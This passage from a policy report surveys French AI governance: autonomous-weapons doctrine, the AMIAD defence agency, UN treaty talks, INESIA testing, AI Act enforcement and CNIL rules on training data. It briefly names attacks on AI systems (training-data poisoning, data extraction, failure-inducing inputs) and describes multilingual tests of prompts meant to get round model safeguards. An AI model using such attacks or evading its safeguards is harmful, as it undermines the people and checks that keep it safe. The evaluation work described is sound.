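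These arguments answer concerns about loss of control better than concerns about misuse. A model can help an attacker without understanding the world as a person does. CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA* ("Only 8% of the French want to accelerate AI") cites the 271 unknown vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Mythos found in the Firefox browser. A red line against putting AI in charge of nuclear weapons, for example, also does not depend on predicting how future systems will work. LeCun's point is stronger against Pause IA, whose demand rests on a forecast about where present models are heading.

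The title of that article comes from a poll that CeSIA commissioned from the firm OpinionWay and published in spring 2026:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Accelerate AI development in France and Europe | 8% |
| Slow it down strongly or pause it temporarily | 42% |
| AI should be "directed above all towards safety, rights and ethics" | 62% |
| AI should be directed towards "performance and innovation" | 21% |
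| Worried that AI could help design chemical or biological weapons | 78% |
| Worried about losing control of some AI systems | 75% |

CeSIA interprets these results as a cross-party democratic mandate against Macron's policy. Its article gives neither the sample size nor the dates of the poll, and CeSIA has an interest in the result. The results are also ambiguous, because half of the respondents chose neither acceleration nor a strong slowdown, and the question about priorities made people choose between two goods when many would want both.

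In 2025, the Pew Research Center, which does not campaign on AI, asked people in 25 countries, including France, the more neutral question of whether they felt more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The median across the countries was 34% more concerned, 16% more excited and 42% equally both. Concern does seem to outweigh enthusiasm, but the middle answer was the most popular when the survey offered one. There is good evidence of public unease, but much weaker evidence that the French want to stop.

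### Which weapons France rejects

Nearly 80% of respondents to CeSIA's poll supported international agreements to ban uses of AI that threaten human life or fundamental rights. The declaration signed in Paris covers only civil applications, so it leaves out weapons, the most obvious such use. France has a separate and more precise policy on weapons.

The policy is a two-tier approach: ban weapons that operate wholly outside human control, and regulate weapons with some autonomous functions. The fullest account of where the line runs is the Comité d’éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l’intégration de l’autonomie dans les systèmes d’armes létaux* (2021). The armed forces minister had asked this advisory committee in January 2020 for an opinion on lethal autonomous weapons. It chose to define categories instead of judging weapons one by one:

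| Category | What the machine can do | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | Detect one kind of object and react to it | A sea mine that detects a warship | Outside the debate |
| Partially autonomous (SALIA in French) | Identify, classify, intercept or engage targets within limits a commander has set | A defence against a swarm of armed drones | Allowed on conditions |
| Fully autonomous (SALA) | Change its own rules for engaging targets, beyond the limits set for it | An attack drone that adds new kinds of target after launch | Rejected |

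The mine and the swarm defence are the committee's examples. The attack drone is hypothetical, because France's position in 2021 was that no fully autonomous weapon existed yet.

The committee opposed the use, manufacture and export of fully autonomous weapons. It argued that such weapons would break the chain of command and violate a constitutional principle that leaves the use of armed force to the country's political authorities. It also said they would offer no assurance of complying with the laws of war and would offend the dignity of soldiers. The ministry condemned them in similar terms when it received the opinion, ActuIA reported. But the committee wanted research on autonomy to continue, partly so that French forces could defend themselves against an enemy with fewer scruples.

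Before using a partially autonomous weapon, a commander must assess the situation, and may then assign tasks to the machine only for a limited time and in a limited area. Only the chain of command may change the objectives during a mission, and it must explicitly approve any new limits, however urgent the situation. One machine may not give another a mission that exceeds the original one. The committee also required technical or organisational safeguards to enforce these limits, because it could imagine cases where a machine that overstepped them would bring a military advantage and a commander might be tempted to accept it.

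The main weakness is that the ban covers so little. A French parliamentary report of 2020 had defined autonomous weapons as those that choose and engage a target without human intervention in a changing environment. The committee would class many such weapons as only partially autonomous, provided a commander had set the area and the time. The ban restricts France very little, because it applies to machines that did not exist and that few armies would want, since they would escape their commanders' control. Nearly all the rules of practical importance are in the conditions for the second tier, which the committee left the armed forces to apply.

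### AMIAD and the military use of AI

Since May 2024 the armed forces have had their own AI agency, AMIAD, which reports directly to the minister. Its job is to turn experiments into equipment that works in the field. According to a ministry text reprinted in AASSDN's *Innovation : AMIAD, une agence clé pour l’IA de défense* (2026), AI has 400 possible uses across the ministry, from weapons and sensors to intelligence analysis and personnel management. AMIAD has its technical centre at Bruz, in Brittany, and a research centre at Palaiseau, near Paris. A classified supercomputer has been available for the most sensitive data since September 2025. ActuIA's *AMIAD inaugurates its research hub and signs partnership with Mistral AI* put the agency's budget at €300 million and its staff at about a hundred in 2025, with plans to triple the staff by 2026. The agency's director, Bertrand Rondepierre,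 worked on the Villani report and later managed research at Google.

At the opening of the Palaiseau centre, where AMIAD and Mistral signed their agreement, the minister gave the agency a project for autonomous robots that operate in packs, according to the Ministère des Armées. The committee's conditions are hard to apply to such robots, which have to divide tasks among themselves, often faster than an officer can follow. Under those conditions, no robot may pass on a mission wider than the one a commander approved.

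The committee's later *Avis sur l’usage des technologies d’intelligence artificielle par les forces armées* goes beyond weapons to cover military AI in general, including the decision aids that the 2021 opinion left out. It recommends that the forces test each system for defined uses, train soldiers to notice when an AI tool has gone wrong, and be able to fight without it. It also accepts that the degree of automation will vary with the commander's judgement of the circumstances. This is realistic, but it makes "human control" a matter of judgement that outsiders will find hard to check.

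### The UN talks and the November 2026 conference

At the Paris summit, 27 countries endorsed a separate declaration on keeping human control over AI-enabled weapons. The European Union (2025) said the declaration restated commitments under the laws of war and set out principles for responsible military use. Binding rules were a matter for the talks in Geneva, where government experts have discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

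France at first doubted that states would agree on a treaty ban and suggested a political declaration on human control, according to Theatrum Belli's *Dissuader demain de l’emploi d’armes nouvelles*. In 2022 it proposed the two-tier approach with Germany and five other European states. Bruun and colleagues report growing support for a two-tier structure, though the usual version would ban any weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. That test is broader than the French one, because a weapon can be under firm command and still be unable to tell a civilian from a soldier. In August 2025 France and ten other European countries argued in a joint paper that the human involvement required by the laws of war depends on the context. A month later France was among 42 states that said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft text. Their statement did not say whether the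 result should be legally binding.

Campaigners want a different line between banned and regulated weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objects that autonomous weapons replace human decisions about life and death with sensors and software. It would ban those whose effects nobody can predict and those aimed at people, and regulate the rest. This proposal also has two tiers, but it would ban autonomous weapons that target people even if a commander approved their use. The coalition Stop Killer Robots makes a similar demand. France replies that armies need fast automated defences against missiles and swarms, and that responsibility stays with the officer who deploys them. This argument is convincing for missile defences, which the ICRC proposal would still permit, but much less so for weapons that select people as targets.

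By September 2026 more than 70 states had accepted the draft as a basis for negotiation, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In October seven states, not including France, formally proposed talks on a new protocol, with 25 days of negotiation in 2027. The seven were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026).

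The convention's review conference began discussing the question in Geneva on 16 November. A clear majority initially supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was then weakened in closed meetings. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At two in the morning on the last night, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone. States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no settled content or legal status. Løvold's publisher favours a treaty, but the change in wording is clear regardless. The agreed text mentions neither prohibitions nor restrictions, the two tiers France had proposed.

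Nicole van Rooijen, who heads Stop Killer Robots, said the delay put civilians at risk while armies were already using AI to choose targets. Campaigners now want talks to continue in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, or outside the UN, as governments did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. France joined both treaties, but Russia and the United States did not. A weapons treaty on the same model would bind French forces but not theirs.

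## Testing and regulating AI: INESIA, the AI Act authorities and the CNIL

INESIA, a network of four existing public bodies, is the main French body for testing AI. The government launched it on 31 January 2025, ten days before the Paris summit. The SGDSN, the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security, steers it together with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate. INESIA does not enforce the law, which is the job of regulators such as the CNIL, the data protection authority, and of the European Commission for general-purpose models.

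### How INESIA is built

Each member brings a different skill. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, knows how attackers break into computer systems. For the summit, it wrote *Développer la confiance dans l’IA à travers une approche par les risques* (2025) with the CNIL, the defence agency AMIAD and the other three members. The paper analyses the cyber risks of AI, and agencies in Germany, Canada and other countries co-signed it. The main attacks on AI systems are corrupting the training data, extracting confidential information from a model, and feeding it inputs that make it fail.

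Inria contributes research on AI and on methods for evaluating it. LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory, has the most practical experience. LNE (2025) reports more than 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotics systems over 15 years. PEReN is a team of data scientists who examine online platforms' algorithms for regulators.

INESIA's three missions are to evaluate the reliability and performance of models, make advanced models secure, and support regulation. Indiplomacy reported that Clara Chappaz, the minister who launched INESIA, told the public that understanding the models would let everyone use AI with confidence. The missions conflict slightly, since a test that reveals a serious danger should reduce confidence.

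The government created no new legal entity for INESIA, so its staff remain employees of the four member organisations. The France 2030 investment plan supports the work, but the government announced no separate budget at the launch. The UK's AI Security Institute is much larger, with about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. It is also a single organisation, which makes it easier to move people onto an urgent test.

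The enterprise directorate and the SGDSN both steer INESIA, and neither is independent of the government. The directorate helps decide what INESIA tests, but it also promotes French AI companies, so a bad result for Mistral would embarrass it. The SGDSN has a different outlook and may counterbalance that interest.

### Access to models and the first tests

INESIA has no power to make a company hand over a model. The British institute lacks that power too and relies on voluntary agreements, which have given it early access to many leading models. It was one of the first bodies outside the United States to test Anthropic's original Mythos, but it did not receive version 5.1, according to an insider cited by Techzine. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not get that version either, after months of wrangling over access to Mythos. INESIA is smaller than the British institute and is unlikely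 to get better access.

The European Commission is in a stronger position because, since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand access to general-purpose models and require developers to reduce the risks of the most advanced ones. Pisonero Hernández explained these powers in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* before they took effect. The AI Act also allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. INESIA can download Mistral's open models, but this provision may be its best route to closed American ones.

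INESIA's early tests were joint exercises in an international network of AI institutes, founded in November 2024 by ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Commission. In one exercise, led by Singapore, participants from nine members tested two open models, one of them Mistral Large, in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as violent crime, privacy and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. People and another language model graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and the automatic grader was more reliable in some languages than in others. The grader's reliability matters for a small institute because automatic grading is the obvious way to test cheaply.

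A further exercise tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. The network treated it mainly as practice in testing methods. An agent can do harm through a long series of actions, so testers have to examine each step as well as the final answer. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

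In September 2026 Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on how to evaluate the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. France 2030 funds it, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). The budget is close to the €15 million that the government's AI Commission proposed in 2024 for all French evaluation capacity, but less than a fifth of what the British institute received in a single year. The programme could still be useful, because nobody has reliable methods for testing the most capable models, and developing a good method costs far less than building a good model. But research on evaluation does not replace a team that can test a new model within days of its release.

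President Macron invited European AI researchers, practitioners and industrialists to the Élysée on 9 November 2026 for a meeting on AI security. The meeting was part of the Global Tech Thinkers series, according to Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). CIANum, the government's advisory council on AI and digital affairs, calls in *AI and Cybersecurity* for a European network of public and private evaluators built around INESIA and leading AI laboratories. It also advises companies not to panic about AI-assisted attacks, but to consider a permanent team that finds and repairs flaws in their own software.

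INESIA released its first publications on 7 December 2026, more than 22 months after its launch. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) presents them as France's attempt to gain influence in AI security while it is far behind the United States and China in building models. This ambition is sensible because testing models costs much less than training them. But 22 months is a long wait when developers release new models every few weeks.

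### Who will enforce the AI Act

Each EU country must choose its own market surveillance authorities, which check whether AI systems on sale or in use comply with the Act. In 2022 the Conseil d'État recommended giving the central role to a strengthened CNIL. The government instead chose to divide the work among 17 existing authorities, under a plan the enterprise directorate published in September 2025.

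Three of the AI Act authorities would handle most of the oversight, according to *EU AI Act Implementation*, an analysis on the site AI-Regulation.com. The CNIL would oversee 15 types of use, the consumer protection directorate (DGCCRF) 14, and Arcom, the regulator of broadcasting and online media, seven. The others would have one to three each. Most companies would therefore deal with a regulator they already know. But the DGCCRF and Arcom would share nearly all of the uses they oversee with at least one other authority, so they would have to agree on who acts first.

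A tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs shows how this would work. The Act classes recruitment as high-risk. The tool's maker must check the training data for bias, document the system, keep records of its operation and design it so that a person can oversee it. The employer must assign someone competent to do so and tell applicants that it uses the tool. If the maker built the tool on a general-purpose model, the work would be divided as follows:

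| Task | Body |
|---|---|
| Check that the tool complies with the Act | CNIL |
| Act as single contact point and coordinate the authorities | DGCCRF |
| Advise on security against attack | ANSSI |
| Help to analyse how the tool ranks people | PEReN |
| Oversee the general-purpose model underneath | European Commission |

If a rejected applicant complained that the tool marks down women, the CNIL could ask the maker for its documents, and PEReN could help it test the tool with pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex. The bias might come from the underlying model, whose developer may be in California. If the CNIL could not get the information it needed about the model, it could ask the Commission's AI Office to obtain it. This division is reasonable, because 27 national regulators could not each investigate the same model, but a fairly ordinary complaint could involve four French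 bodies and the Commission.

The shared technical support is probably the best part of the plan. Few of the 17 authorities could afford to hire AI specialists, and they would otherwise compete for the same people. ANSSI and PEReN would also bring experience from INESIA, which is the main link between France's testing and its regulation.

France missed the EU deadline of 2 August 2025 for officially designating its AI Act authorities. The government published its plan a month later. Designation needs a vote in Parliament. The government put it in a bill adapting French law to various EU rules, then took it out. The Senate passed that bill in February 2026. Designation was still incomplete in June, according to Agent Liability's *France AI regulation* (2026), a guide for companies, and Parliament does not appear to have completed it since.

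The Act remains in force despite the delay. Its bans on certain uses, such as systems that infer employees' emotions at work, have applied since February 2025. Since 2 August 2026, companies have also had to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot and label deepfakes (realistic images, sound or video that AI has made or altered). *Intelligence artificielle : à partir du 2 août 2026, la transparence devient obligatoire* (Wery, 2026) explains who must do what. But without a designated authority, people in France have no clear place to complain under the Act, and companies have no official contact for questions.

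French regulators can still use their older powers. The CNIL can investigate the CV tool under data protection law, which limits fully automated decisions, and the DGCCRF can punish misleading commercial practices. The gap matters most when a company breaks only the AI Act, and less for general-purpose models, which the Commission oversees whether or not France has designated an authority.

### The Digital Omnibus

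The EU has also given France more time. Companies were supposed to meet the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026, but the technical standards for complying with them were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. France and Germany had asked for a one-year delay. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and the amendment took effect in late July, just before the original deadline.

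| Duties | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Commission enforcement for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The maker of the CV tool can therefore sell it for 16 more months, until 2 December 2027, without the checks that the Act will then require, though data protection and discrimination law still apply.

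The European Union's *Règlement 2026/1744* (2026) justifies its changes to the AI Act as targeted fixes to problems in applying it. In *L'omnibus numérique européen*, the French senators Morin-Desailly and Daniel (2026) accept that fixed new dates were the best option for companies, which need to know what to prepare for. But they call the delay a relative failure of European decision-making and object to rewriting rules in a hurry under pressure from the large platforms. They also regret that the package sets no targets for reducing AI's use of energy and water.

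The senators' criticism is fair, but some of it also applies to France. If the original deadline had held, the high-risk rules would have started in August 2026 with no French authority clearly in charge of them. The delay gives Parliament until December 2027 to designate the authorities, although a presidential election will take up part of that time.

### The CNIL and training data

The CNIL could act before the AI Act applied because the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, already covers the training of models on personal data. Text from the web contains a lot of personal data, including names, opinions and illnesses that people have described on forums. Developers cannot realistically ask all these people for consent. In June 2025 the CNIL confirmed that developers can often rely instead on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that does not require consent but has three conditions.

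The developer's interest, such as building a new service, must be lawful and clearly defined. The developer must need the personal data, so it has to consider whether less data, or anonymous data, would be enough. The effects on the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's interest, taking into account what they could reasonably expect. For example, someone who posts on a public blog can expect more readers than someone who writes to a small support group.

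The CNIL has more specific rules for scraping, the automatic copying of web pages. Developers must decide in advance what data to collect, and they must delete any irrelevant data. They must not scrape sites that clearly prohibit it, for example through robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated programs. The CNIL also suggests leaving out sites that hold a lot of sensitive information and letting people object before training begins.

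A model can memorise personal data during training and later repeat it. The CNIL considers that the GDPR can apply to such a model, so developers must test whether outsiders could extract the data. It is working with ANSSI, PEReN and academic researchers on PANAME, a tool for these tests. If a person asks for their data to be removed and retraining would be disproportionate, the CNIL may accept a filter that stops the model from producing it.

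In September 2024 Meta, Spotify and others complained in an open letter that European data protection authorities had left them unsure which data they could use. The CNIL's guidance answers part of the complaint, but developers still have to judge the balance of interests themselves and may learn years later that the CNIL disagrees.

Privacy groups think the CNIL and its European counterparts have conceded too much. The Austrian group noyb argued in 2025 that Meta needed consent to train AI on Facebook and Instagram users' posts. It pointed out that people who object after training can hardly remove their data from the model. That May, a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta, accepting legitimate interest as a legal basis in a preliminary ruling.

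The case for consent is stronger against Meta than against a developer that scrapes the open web. Meta knows its users and could ask them with one click, whereas a developer like Mistral cannot contact everyone mentioned on a web page. Requiring consent for all web text would effectively end training on it in Europe. The CNIL's approach is a workable compromise, but it depends on the CNIL checking that developers filter their data, which is difficult when they keep that data secret.

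Another part of the Digital Omnibus may soon loosen the rules by narrowing the definition of personal data and making it easier to use sensitive data for AI. Morin-Desailly and Daniel oppose both changes, arguing that AI should get no privileges in the use of health or biometric data without sufficient guarantees. Unlike the delay for high-risk systems, this part was still under negotiation when they published their report in May 2026.

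### Copyright, cameras and deepfakes

There is a separate copyright dispute over the books and articles in training data. In March 2025 the French publishers' association and two authors' groups sued Meta in Paris for using their works without permission. Because such cases are hard to prove, the Senate passed a bill on 8 April 2026 that would shift the burden of proof. If there were signs that a developer had used a work, a court would presume that it had, unless the developer proved otherwise. The Assemblée nationale was due to take up the bill on 19 November. *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* (Boero, 2026) reports that technology companies warned that some models could disappear from France, without naming any.

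For the 2024 Olympics, France allowed police and transport operators to test software that searches camera footage for events such as crowd surges or abandoned bags. The law excluded facial recognition. An official evaluation found that the software detected people in forbidden areas fairly well but abandoned objects poorly. Parliament has since extended the trial to the end of 2027.

The SREN law of May 2024 made it a crime to publish a deepfake of someone without their consent, unless it is obvious or clearly stated that the content is artificial. Sexual deepfakes are illegal even with a label, and publishing one online is punishable by up to three years in prison and a €75,000 fine. These offences apply to the person who shares the image, so France also pushed for the EU ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026.

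A commission that CIANum set up at the government's request examined the wider effects of generative AI, particularly on children. Its report, which reached the Élysée in the autumn of 2026, warns that people may hand over too much of their thinking to AI, become emotionally dependent on it, or suffer more online abuse. According to Le Fil IA's *Nos vulnérabilités face à l’IA générative* (2026), the report states that the equivalent of one pupil in every class said in 2025 that they had been the victim of a sexual deepfake.
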